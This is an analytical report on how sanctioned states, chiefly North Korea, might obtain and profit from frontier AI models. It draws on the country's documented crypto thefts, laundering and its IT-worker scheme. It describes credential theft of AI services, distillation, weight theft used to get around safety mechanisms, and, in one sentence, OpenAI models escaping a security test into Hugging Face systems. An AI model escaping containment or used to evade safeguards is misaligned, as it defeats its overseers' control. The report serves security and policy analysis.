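# How sanctioned states could obtain, use and profit from frontier AI models

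## Sanctioned states, model weights and what it takes to run a model

Here, a sanctioned state is a government under broad trade and financial sanctions. North Korea is the main case, with Iran and Russia for comparison. Sanctions shut all three out of much of the legal market for advanced chips, cloud computing and artificial intelligence. The question is whether they could still obtain frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, and then use them to make money or improve their hacking.

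The question became more pressing on October 31, 2026, when the FBI accused North Korea of stealing more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance two days earlier (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The theft took only minutes, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Rough outside estimates put North Korea's yearly output at around $30 billion, so this one theft may have brought in a fifth of that, before any losses from laundering the money. Meanwhile, leading American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in North Korea, Iran or Russia. Anthropic has also kept some of its strongest hacking capabilities for vetted defenders, under a trusted-access scheme called Project Glasswing.

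### What weights are, and who holds them

A large AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. The developer starts with random values and adjusts them using enormous amounts of text until the model's predictions become good. The finished numbers are the model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines them as the "learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities of an AI model". Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and fairly ordinary software can run the model without the developer's help.

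That makes them unusual to guard, because so much expense ends up in so small an object. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, describes the weights as in effect a single computer file and treats access to it as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is a slight overstatement, because the original developer also has the training data, the code, the people who know how to repair and extend the model, and usually a better model on the way. RAND's more careful wording, reproduced in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), is that in some cases, though not all, the weights would let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. A thief with too few chips to run the model gains little from the weights, an exception that matters a good deal for a state under sanctions.

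Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights. If they do, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own machines. Nobody can recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret and lets customers send requests to its servers, so it can refuse whole countries, watch for misuse and close accounts. How well this restricts access depends on how secure the weights are and how well the developer checks its customers.

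### Why running a model costs so much less than training it

Language models handle text in small pieces, words or parts of words, that engineers call tokens. To write one more token, a computer passes the text through the model's layers once, multiplying by the weights as it goes, and picks a likely continuation. This is inference. In training, the computer makes the same pass, then a second one in reverse to work out how much each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. A common rule of thumb puts the work of training on one token at about three times the work of running the model on it:

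training work ≈ 3 × tokens in the training data × work of running one token

Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. By this rule, training it took as much computing as running it on 45 trillion tokens. Generating a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens, takes roughly one 35-millionth of the computing used for training.

The saving is per use, though, so a company with hundreds of millions of users can spend more on inference than it spent on training, and a government running thousands of AI agents day and night would face the same kind of cost. There is also a minimum hardware requirement, however little the model is used. The whole model normally has to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that run it, and the largest models need at least a full server of them.

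Distillation copies some of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes accelerators, but far fewer than reaching the same ability from scratch. The best-known cases are Chinese. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft's researchers had observed by 2024 people allegedly tied to the Chinese developer DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, and that disclosures in February 2026 documented distillation on an industrial scale. A state that could not distil a closed model itself might still benefit if a company elsewhere did so and published the resulting model.

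Criminals also steal access to models without stealing the models themselves. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's incident responders call this "LLMJacking". Thieves take a company's credentials for an AI service, resell the access and leave the company with the bill, which in some cases passed $100,000 in a day. Google attributes these thefts to financially motivated groups in several regions and names no government. But the method would suit a sanctioned state well, because the victim's account provides both the model and the computing power to run it.

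### How the three states differ

North Korea is very poor and very good at hacking, which is an unusual combination. The fullest public account of its cyber programme is *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that reports on breaches of UN sanctions on the country. The MSMT judges that the programme's sophistication is approaching that of China's and Russia's. This judgement rests on information from participating governments that outsiders cannot check, but the scale of the thefts supports it. North Korea stole at least $2.84 billion in cryptocurrency between January 2024 and September 2025 by the MSMT's count, which excludes thefts that its members could not firmly attribute.

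| | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy | Around $30 billion a year, on rough outside estimates | Several hundred billion dollars | Around $2 trillion |
| Hacking | Close to the top rank; steals money as a source of state revenue | Experienced in espionage and disruptive attacks, with no record of theft on North Korea's scale | Among the strongest state programmes, alongside a large criminal underworld |
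| Chips | No advanced chip industry | No advanced chip industry; buys through intermediaries | Makes only old generations of chip; buys newer ones through third countries |
| Main partners | China, and increasingly Russia | China, long the main buyer of its oil, and Russia | China, with military help from Iran and North Korea |

Iran and Russia have oil and gas to sell, even if at a discount and through middlemen. North Korea has little that anyone may legally buy, which largely explains why its government treats hacking as a source of foreign income. It also runs the IT-worker scheme, placing its own staff in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and taking their pay. Russia is larger, so it could buy smuggled accelerators on a scale that would strain Iran's finances, and it has far more trained engineers to use them.

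None of this would work as it does without China. The MSMT found between 1,000 and 1,500 North Korean IT workers there, the overwhelming majority of those it knew of, and at least fifteen Chinese banks through which North Korea had laundered money. Russia's role is growing, and the MSMT also found plans to send 40,000 North Korean labourers there, including several delegations of IT workers. The table leaves out China because it is not short of resources. It has its own chip designers and some of the world's leading AI developers, whose open-weight models anyone can download, so it is a supplier to the three states. It is also the chief rival of the United States in AI and is itself a target of American chip controls. Chinese companies have their own uses for scarce accelerators, so a smuggler who wants to sell some to Pyongyang has to outbid them.

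### The sanctions and who watches them

Of the three states, only North Korea is under UN sanctions that every permanent member of the Security Council voted for and none has since declared void. The MSMT lists ten relevant resolutions, from 2006 to 2017. They freeze the assets of named organisations, require every UN member to block money that could help the weapons programmes, and forbid work permits for North Koreans. Governments also had until December 2019 to send home North Koreans already earning income abroad. The last resolution, 2397, bans the sale to North Korea of whole customs categories of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers. Shipping an accelerator there therefore breaches UN sanctions whoever made it, but a published model can be downloaded without passing through customs.

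UN sanctions on North Korea are enforced less strictly than they are written. Until 2024, a UN Panel of Experts investigated breaches and reported to the Security Council. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and the panel disbanded the next month. That October, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to fill the gap: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The MSMT's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025) explains this purpose and calls for the panel's return. China and Russia, the two countries that matter most to North Korea's sanctions evasion, do not take part, so they can dismiss the findings as the work of North Korea's adversaries. The MSMT does have good sources, including blockchain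 analysts and security companies that contributed directly.

Whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force is disputed. The Security Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran in January 2016 under the nuclear deal. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the deal's "snapback" clause to restore them, but Russia and China refused to recognise the step. The American embargo is older and more burdensome. The US Treasury enforces its financial restrictions, and the Commerce Department enforces its controls on exports of goods and technology. The US government also penalises foreign companies that deal with Iran.

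Russia can veto UN sanctions, so it faces none. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and others impose their own, which cover advanced chips and which they greatly expanded after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. They coordinate their lists, but no body comparable to the old UN panel monitors them all, so the public evidence is uneven. Investigators have described North Korea's thefts in great detail, but information about Russia's and Iran's purchases of computing power comes from scattered prosecutions, trade data and journalism.

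### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites AI companies' own analyses, which indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools to assist in cyber operations. Using a model is different from stealing one, and the best-known early cases of weights getting out were leaks of files that the developer had shared, not break-ins. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, and in early 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

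In October 2026, by contrast, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. The company's investigation found that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese trade report on the same notice, specifically lists unfinished model weights among the data that the intruders reached. Outsiders have therefore probably reached some model weights, but these belonged to customers of a hosting company and the models were unfinished. Fireworks' evidence suggests that a criminal group seeking money was responsible for the first breach, and the company has not said who was behind the second.

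In another break-in, in July 2026, a set of OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and got into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models and infrastructure that much of the industry shares. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no sign of tampering with public models.

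As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state or anyone else has stolen a frontier developer's finished weights. Such a theft could still have happened without becoming public. When North Korea empties a cryptocurrency exchange, the loss appears on a public ledger and the customers want their money back; the FBI named a culprit for the Binance theft within two days. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

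Anthropic wrote in its November 2026 stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. North Korea's IT workers operate this way, although the passage she quotes names no country. The Financial Times reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic sit at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, that level is enough to stop criminals but not governments. Anthropic disputes the rating.

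### Three views of what happens next

One view is that sanctioned states will steal model weights, because they have the hackers to do it and a single successful theft would give them a model that a developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars or more to make. Another is that they do not need to, because open-weight models, distilled copies and accounts under false names already give them most of what they want at much lower risk. A third is that computing power is the real limit, and a state without accelerators cannot profit much from any model, however it obtained the model.

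The first two views differ over how much a closed frontier model is worth to a thief compared with the best free one, and the answer changes with each release. The view about computing power is compatible with either, and if it is right, chip smuggling and rented or stolen cloud access deserve more attention than the security of the weights. Any forecast has to rest on public evidence: indictments, sanctions notices, victims' disclosures, companies' reports on misuse and researchers' measurements. This evidence is biased towards detected operations, and it covers North Korea's theft of money much more fully than any of the three governments' use of AI.

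## State cryptocurrency theft and laundering: the documented record

Cryptocurrency theft is the best-documented part of this subject because investigators can follow every transfer of a stolen coin on the public blockchain. The proceeds also largely determine how much North Korea could spend on AI, including smuggled accelerators and rented servers. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), cryptocurrency theft and arms sales to Russia together brought in most of North Korea's foreign currency earnings in 2024.

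### The thefts

North Korea's hackers started with banks, and in 2016 they stole $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh. Around the same time, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the intelligence agency that commands the country's most capable hackers, formed a team to steal cryptocurrency. Sanctions were tightening, and the new cryptocurrency exchanges, which hold and trade coins for customers, were growing fast with immature security. One of the groups that came out of this team is known as TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for its campaign.

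The MSMT calculated its totals with Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, and Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in 2024, about 50% more than in 2023, and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. These totals cover 40 thefts, most of them small. The four largest (Bybit, DMM Bitcoin, PlayDapp and WazirX) account for four-fifths of the money, and Bybit alone for just over half. TraderTraitor carried out all four. The amount stolen in a year therefore depends mostly on whether one or two big operations succeed, so an average of past years is a poor guide to the next one.

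The Bybit theft, on February 21, 2025, was the largest on record at the time. Fortune (2026) put it at $1.46 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea in a public notice five days later. Bybit covered its customers' losses, but some smaller exchanges fared worse. DMM Bitcoin in Japan shut down, and WazirX in India stopped normal operations after losing 45 percent of its users' assets.

In April 2026 hackers robbed two decentralised finance services, which offer trading and lending through automated code. TRM Labs, another tracing company, estimated that they took $292 million from KelpDAO and about $285 million from Drift Protocol, according to Particle.news' *North Korea Denies Cyber-Theft Allegations and Warns of Countermeasures* (2026). These two thefts account for all of the $577 million that TRM Labs attributed to North Korea for the year through April.

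On the evening of October 29, thieves robbed Binance, the world's largest exchange by trading volume. They emptied its internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains, most of them within about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The Korea Times' *FBI says N. Korea responsible for over $6 bil. crypto theft* (2026) reports that TRM Labs had blamed TraderTraitor and estimated the loss at $6.36 billion before the FBI named North Korea; most press reports say about $6.3 billion. The security firm CertiK had earlier counted $6.75 billion in North Korean thefts over a decade, according to Modern Consensus' *North Korean Hackers ‘Industrialized’ Crypto Theft*, and the Binance theft nearly doubled that total.

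| Date | Victim | Value when stolen | Who blamed North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | PlayDapp, a gaming platform | $290 million | MSMT |
| May 2024 | DMM Bitcoin, a Japanese exchange | $308 million | FBI and Japanese police |
| July 2024 | WazirX, an Indian exchange | $235 million | United States, Japan and South Korea |
| February 2025 | Bybit, a Dubai exchange | $1.46 billion | FBI |
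| April 2026 | KelpDAO | $292 million | TRM Labs |
| April 2026 | Drift Protocol | About $285 million | TRM Labs |
| October 2026 | Binance | $6.36 billion (TRM Labs); more than $6 billion (FBI) | FBI, TRM Labs and Binance |

### How the thieves get in

Large exchanges keep many of their coins in "cold" wallets, which stay offline except when staff move funds, and they usually require several people to approve a transfer. A thief has to trick the approvers into signing a malicious transaction or take over the system that carries out their instructions. In most cases investigators have reconstructed, the hackers gained access through one employee, often at a supplier.

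In the DMM Bitcoin theft, that employee worked at Ginco, which provided DMM's wallet system. The FBI said the hackers tricked the employee with a fake pre-employment test, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024). The MSMT adds that a hacker posing as a recruiter had contacted the employee on LinkedIn a few months before the theft. Once inside Ginco's network, the group altered DMM's own transfer requests.

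The hackers reached Bybit through a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The MSMT thinks the hackers probably posed as recruiters again. They changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so that people who believed they were approving a routine internal transfer handed over control of a cold wallet. No more than about three weeks passed between the first email to the developer and the theft, although some accounts of these groups stress their patience.

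Binance's preliminary account is similar, except that the employee worked for Binance. The company said hackers may have got in through a software engineer's laptop and were then able to approve withdrawals, Radcliffe reported. Investigators do not yet agree on how the hackers would have reached the engineer. In November 2026 the FBI disrupted a separate North Korean campaign of fake video meetings that had brought in more than $400 million over 18 months. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether that campaign had played a part in the Binance theft (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*).

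The WazirX theft fits this pattern less well. Each transfer needed three signatures from WazirX and one from its supplier, Liminal. An investigation found no evidence that the hackers had compromised the three WazirX devices, and Liminal has rejected WazirX's accusations against it. The public record is also thinner for the thefts of April 2026. PCrisk's *North Korean Hackers Claim 76% Of Crypto Theft In 2026* describes hackers who manipulated insiders for months and then carried out a theft in minutes, but this is a secondary account from a security news site.

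These operations involve many failed attempts. CryptoCore, a North Korean group closely related to TraderTraitor, contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies during 2024. The MSMT names three companies that suffered large losses after their staff were deceived, totaling about $25 million according to its tables. Approaching people takes few resources, so the operations can be worthwhile for North Korea even if almost every attempt fails.

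### From stolen coins to cash

Exchanges and tracing companies start watching stolen coins within hours, so a thief cannot simply sell them. Laundering means moving stolen funds to hide their origin so that someone can spend them. The MSMT and the private analysts describe much the same laundering process after each large theft.

The hackers first convert what they took into major coins such as ether and bitcoin, because no company issues those coins or can cancel them. Stablecoins, whose value tracks the dollar, do have issuers, and an issuer can freeze any wallet that holds its coins. After the Binance theft, the FBI saw TraderTraitor converting the money mainly into ether.

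The hackers then spread the coins over many wallets, move them between blockchains and pass some of them through services that pool many people's coins to obscure who owns which. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reported thousands of seemingly automated transactions in the days after that theft. Elliptic, another tracing company, found that the launderers avoided any direct transfer between the wallets holding stolen coins and the wallets receiving them. It had seen a similar technique after the Bybit theft.

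Brokers in China usually convert the stolen coins into ordinary money. They accept the coins privately, keep a cut and pay out the rest, often into Chinese bank accounts held under other people's names. American prosecutors have pursued such brokers for years. In 2020 they charged two men with laundering more than $100 million from a 2018 theft (Justice Department, *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency*). Later that year they filed a complaint tracing the proceeds of two more thefts to Chinese brokers (Justice Department, *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts*). Since 2023, members of the MSMT have given China the names of several brokers and bank details for some of them. China has not indicated that it took any action.

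It is unclear how long North Korea stays involved in the laundering. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hacking at the security company DTEX, says that TraderTraitor immediately passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. If so, North Korea gets less money but sooner, and under a lump-sum deal the launderers bear the loss if anyone later freezes the coins. The MSMT reports that the hackers often do much of the laundering themselves and hire help when the sums are large. After the Bybit theft, they probably gave some of the work to Chinese intermediaries. A Hong Kong broker had helped cash out more than $100 million by April 2025, and a broker in Russia handled at least $60 million, including some of the Bybit money.

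Governments have described the role of Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, in more detail than that of any other firm. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that North Korean hackers had used Huione's payments arm to launder at least $37.6 million stolen from DMM Bitcoin and in three thefts in June 2023. According to FinCEN, a North Korean with close ties to the Reconnaissance General Bureau moved money between 2022 and 2024 with the help of Huione officials who knew about the North Korean connection. Three governments raised the matter with Cambodia in late 2024. Cambodia's central bank then declined to renew Huione's payments licence, but the company kept operating. FinCEN cut Huione off from the American financial system in October 2025. DMM alone had lost $308 million, so the sum that investigators have tied to Huione is a small part of the total. Less is publicly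 known about the channels that handled most of the money.

Thieves without this kind of network can be unable to move or cash out what they steal. In March 2024 a developer at the online game Munchables, who was probably one of North Korea's IT workers, took $62.5 million from it. Transfer limits and waiting periods made it hard to move the money to another blockchain. The thief cashed out $6,220 and returned the funds the next day.

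### How much of the money survives

Until Binance, victims and governments recovered very little from the big thefts. WMAL (2025) lists four thefts from 2023, worth about $37 million, $100 million, $138 million and $107 million. In November 2025 the Justice Department sought forfeiture of just over $15 million connected with them, about 4 percent of the total, though prosecutors said they were still tracing more. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in April 2025 that just under 4 percent of the funds stolen from his company had been frozen.

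North Korea had probably cashed out the rest of the Bybit money by September 2025. The MSMT states in one place that all of the money had been cashed out, and in another that it "likely" had been. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 4 percent that was frozen. If they are roughly right, the launderers cashed out about $1.4 billion in seven months, or about $200 million a month.

A much larger share of the money stolen from Binance was frozen, seized or returned than at Bybit, partly because the thieves took so many stablecoins. Tether, the largest issuer, froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main sweep, and its rival Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown. By November 12, various companies had frozen a total of $2.7 billion, and the Justice Department had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. On November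 23 the department moved to forfeit over $1.1 billion. Its *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the total frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion. This is about 46 percent of TRM Labs' total, more than ten times the proportion at Bybit.

Binance has so far recovered only a small part of this. By December 2 it had recovered $28 million with help from the company BitGo, and The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) called that the first major recovery. For this report's question, it matters more that North Korea cannot spend frozen coins, whether or not Binance recovers them.

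About $3.5 billion remains. Two days after the theft, TRM Labs located some $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin under the thieves' control. What North Korea will eventually have to spend is roughly:

spendable money = value stolen − amount frozen − brokers' cut and other costs ± changes in coin prices

The brokers' cut is the least certain item. North Korea would end up with about $2.8 billion if that cut and the other costs came to a fifth of the remaining $3.5 billion, and about $1.75 billion if they came to half. At the pace of the Bybit laundering, cashing out $3.5 billion would take about a year and a half, and companies could freeze more of it in the meantime. The launderers may have become faster since 2025, but brokers who take on more risk or work faster would presumably want a larger share.

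### Where the money goes

American officials regularly say that stolen cryptocurrency pays for North Korea's weapons. Much of the case for this is that the hackers work for bodies the UN has sanctioned for their part in the weapons programmes, and that the state can spend money from any source on any purpose. Investigators much less often trace a particular theft directly to a weapons dealer.

The clearest published example concerns Axie Infinity, an online game from which North Korean hackers took more than $600 million in March 2022. According to the MSMT, a representative of Green Pine, a UN-sanctioned arms-trading company under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, controlled accounts in Cambodia that held part of the proceeds. This links the stolen money to an arms trader, but not to any particular purchase.

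North Korean trading officials have also used stablecoins for payments. In 2024 a North Korean company tried to buy Russian fuel with them, and in 2025 a procurement agent planned to use them to buy an armoured vehicle for nearly $1 million. North Korea also sold military communications equipment to a customer in Laos, who paid partly in stablecoins, and officials had a contract to sell more than $10 million worth of portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan. The agent who planned to buy the armoured vehicle had also tried to sell several tons of gold for about $300 million.

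Several of these deals were only planned or attempted, and some would have brought money in. The MSMT does not link the coins in any of them to a particular theft, and none involved accelerators or cloud computing. They still show that North Korean officials can settle bills abroad without a bank, and that some suppliers and customers will deal with them on those terms. North Korea could pay a smuggler of accelerators in the same way. The weak point for North Korea is again the issuer, Tether, which can freeze its coins and does so when law enforcement agencies ask.

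### How firm the figures are

North Korea denies all of this. Its foreign ministry has called American claims about its hacking fabricated, Particle.news reported. The FBI's alerts do not settle the matter by themselves, because they give the bureau's conclusion and the thieves' wallet addresses but little of the evidence. Outsiders can use the addresses to see where the money went, but not who controls it. The attribution of the Binance theft has further support, because TRM Labs and a second analytics firm had blamed TraderTraitor by the time of the FBI's alert. The attribution given here for the April 2026 thefts comes from TRM Labs alone, which sells tracing services. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, but getting a big case wrong would also damage its reputation.

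The totals vary with the method of counting. Fortune gives $2 billion for 2025 and the MSMT gives $1.65 billion, but the MSMT figure runs only to September and leaves out doubtful cases. The MSMT report also contains errors. Its text puts CryptoCore's thefts up to May 2025 at no less than $33.5 million, while its tables attribute about $82 million to the group. It gives withdrawals by Bybit's customers after the theft as $4 million, citing a news article whose headline gives $4 billion. These errors do not change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on any single number in the report.

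The value of coins when stolen can also far exceed what a thief could get for them. The PlayDapp hackers created a huge number of new tokens in the platform's own currency. The $290 million figure is based on the tokens' price before the theft, and there were nowhere near enough buyers at that price. Without PlayDapp, the MSMT's total for 2024 falls by about a quarter.

TRM Labs calculated that North Korea was responsible for about 76 percent of losses to cryptocurrency hacks in the first four months of 2026. Nelson's headline, *76% of all crypto stolen in 2026 is now in North Korea*, overstates this finding. The 76 percent excludes fraud, a much larger category. The same article cites an FBI finding that Americans lost more than $11 billion to cryptocurrency scams in 2025. Stolen coins also do not reach North Korea until someone has laundered them.

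### Is North Korea still poor?

In an economy of roughly $30 billion a year, the thefts of 2024 equal about 4 percent of annual output and those of 2025 about 7 percent, using Fortune's total. The Binance theft equals a fifth of annual output at its full value, or 12 percent without the frozen coins. If brokers and other costs took half of the remainder, it would still be worth about 6 percent.

Foreign currency is a better yardstick, because most of what North Korea produces cannot be used to buy things abroad. According to the MSMT, cryptocurrency theft made up about a third of the country's foreign-currency revenue in 2024, before any losses from laundering, which implies total revenue of around $3.6 billion. The Binance money that nobody has frozen is therefore worth about as much as everything North Korea earned abroad that year. The MSMT thinks 2024 was probably a better year than those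 before the sanctions of 2016 and 2017.

North Korea can still fairly be called resource-poor, but the term understates what its government can spend on a priority. The government could now cover the cost of training a frontier model. Getting the hardware, the electricity and enough experienced engineers would be much harder.

The money also goes to missiles, fuel and luxuries for the elite, and nobody outside the government knows how it sets its priorities. The Binance theft may be exceptional, since exchanges will presumably change how they approve withdrawals, and issuers have now had practice at freezing coins quickly. A planner in Pyongyang could reasonably count on about $1 billion in a typical year, before laundering costs, and treat anything more as luck.

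Iran and Russia do not depend on theft as North Korea does. Their oil and gas bring in more than North Korea has ever stolen, but that revenue also has to pay for running a much larger state and, in Russia's case, a war.

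## The view that sanctioned states will steal model weights

The argument that sanctioned states will steal frontier models starts from the fact that a model costs much more to develop than to copy. The leading American developers refuse to sell to North Korea, but its hackers already steal things that the country cannot buy, and its IT workers hold jobs inside foreign technology companies. Getting caught would bring North Korea few new penalties, because it is already under almost every sanction that other governments could agree on. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) calls it "an aggressive and highly risk-acceptant threat actor".

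Faisal reported that the security reviewers who assessed OpenAI and Anthropic also feared "catastrophic misuse" of stolen models, though mostly with China in mind. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same reviews, the fear was that whoever held the weights could use a model's abilities without supervision and get around its safety mechanisms.

38 North, a research site run by the Stimson Center in Washington, published a version of this argument about North Korea in *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*. According to the paper, North Korea has "authorized" some of its IT workers to steal intellectual property from their employers. Some also look for jobs at AI-focused organisations, and what they take could help the country's own AI projects. The paper does not mention model weights, but they would be an obvious target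 for such a worker at a frontier developer.

### Stolen weapons technology

North Korea has already stolen technology and built things with it. According to the MSMT, it stole South Korean and British designs for semiconductors, uranium processing, air defence and missiles, then adopted the technology. The reconnaissance satellite it launched in 2023 carried stolen South Korean optical equipment. Stolen South Korean launch technology also sped up its development of submarine-launched missiles. The MSMT relies largely on South Korean newspapers and the news agency Yonhap for these claims.

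The thefts have continued. In May 2024 Andariel, a hacking group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, broke into several South Korean defence companies through a security product the companies used and took large amounts of technical data, including weapons designs. American prosecutors have charged a member of the same group with extorting money from hospitals. The proceeds paid for servers that the group used to steal data from NASA, the US Air Force, several defence contractors and a Chinese energy company.

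North Korean hackers who steal cryptocurrency sometimes steal technology too. In December 2024 TraderTraitor, the group blamed for the Bybit and Binance thefts, broke into the Chinese drone maker DJI to get information about its research, even though North Korea depends on China more than on any other country. This is probably the best single precedent for the theft of model weights.

The weapons thefts are a weaker guide to what North Korea could do with a stolen model. The missile designs went to a programme that had employed engineers and run factories for decades. North Korea also stole semiconductor designs, but it still has no advanced chip industry. Weights are more like a finished product than a blueprint, so a thief would not need to build a factory, but it would need enough accelerators to run the model.

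### The IT-worker scheme

North Korea's IT workers, who hold remote jobs under false names, could give the country access to company systems that hackers would have to break into. They often have paid helpers in the employer's country. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) counted 1,000 to 2,000 of these workers outside North Korea in early 2025, and several hundred more inside it.

| Where the workers were | Estimated number, early 2025 |
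|---|---|
| China | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Russia | 150 to 300 |
| Laos | 20 to 40 |
| Four African countries (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania) | Fewer than 45 in total |
| Cambodia | Unknown |
| North Korea itself | 450 to 1,200 |

These numbers are well below the 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad that the UN's former panel estimated in 2023. Part of the difference reflects a real fall, because some countries have sent workers home and more of them now work from North Korea. During 2024, China sent back groups of up to a few hundred North Korean labourers, including IT workers. The MSMT's members also gave China details of four IT-worker delegations that year, but China has not indicated that it acted on this information. In Russia, several companies had contracts in early 2025 to employ more IT workers, including about 140 in Vladivostok and 100 at a college in Moscow.

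The scheme probably earned between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the MSMT's other figures. The MSMT puts average earnings at about $10,000 a month, so even 3,200 workers, the highest total in its count, would bring in about $384 million a year. Reaching $800 million would take an average of $250,000 each a year. Some workers do earn that much, often by holding several jobs at once, but either the true total is nearer the bottom of the range or there are more workers than the MSMT counted, and it describes its count as conservative.

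The workers' managers set monthly quotas, and the workers keep little of what they earn, in some cases as little as 5 to 10 percent. The rest goes to superiors, partners and the state bodies that sent them.

The risk of weight theft depends partly on whether North Korean IT workers are mainly earners or mainly spies. The MSMT treats them as part of the country's hacking programme. It reports that one IT worker helped a hacker choose cryptocurrency executives as targets, and that one team planted malicious software at its leader's direction. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* objects that this blurs two groups with different skills and purposes, and that the MSMT never settles whether earning money is the workers' main mission. The theft from the game Munchables supports the objection, because the thieves could write the game's code but could not launder the money.

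The objection seems right for most of the workers. A worker who must bring in $10,000 a month has a strong reason to keep the job and avoid suspicion, and theft usually ends the job. But one well-placed employee with different instructions might be enough to steal weights, and 38 North's paper on AI describes a small group with roughly that role.

### Workers who took data

The fullest public account of data theft by IT workers comes from American prosecutors. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges over a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. The scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 American companies, many in the Fortune 500. The workers brought in more than $5 million. The companies lost at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

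One of the companies was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. According to prosecutors, between about January 19 and April 2, 2024, a conspirator overseas accessed the company's laptop and files without permission and took technical data, some of it marked as subject to American arms-export controls. The department did not name the company or list an AI model among the stolen data in either of its two announcements about the case.

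Two Americans who had run the scheme from New Jersey pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering, and one also pleaded guilty to identity theft. They received sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The other eight defendants, six Chinese and two Taiwanese nationals, were still at large, so nobody has tested the claim about the defence data at trial. The case shows how an employee hired for a salary could also become a source of military technology.

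A second indictment, which the department announced the same day, shows how long such people can wait before stealing. It charges four North Koreans over thefts from a blockchain company in Atlanta and a cryptocurrency company in Serbia. One of the men allegedly joined the Atlanta company in December 2020 and took about $740,000 in March 2022, once his employer trusted him with its funds. Another allegedly joined the Serbian company in May 2021, recommended a colleague who was also North Korean, and took about $175,000 in February 2022. In a third case, investigators said a serving American soldier with a secret clearance had taken money to host computers for the scheme at home in California. The victims included a defence contractor and a semiconductor distributor, according to The Stack's *DoJ says US soldier with "secret" clearance took money*.

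IT workers have also begun using stolen data to extort employers that dismiss them. Mandiant told the MSMT that this extortion had increased since late October 2024 and had moved on to larger companies. Recently dismissed workers threatened to publish their former employers' data, including source code, or give it to a competitor. Before that, dismissed workers had more often tried to get another of their false identities hired at the same company.

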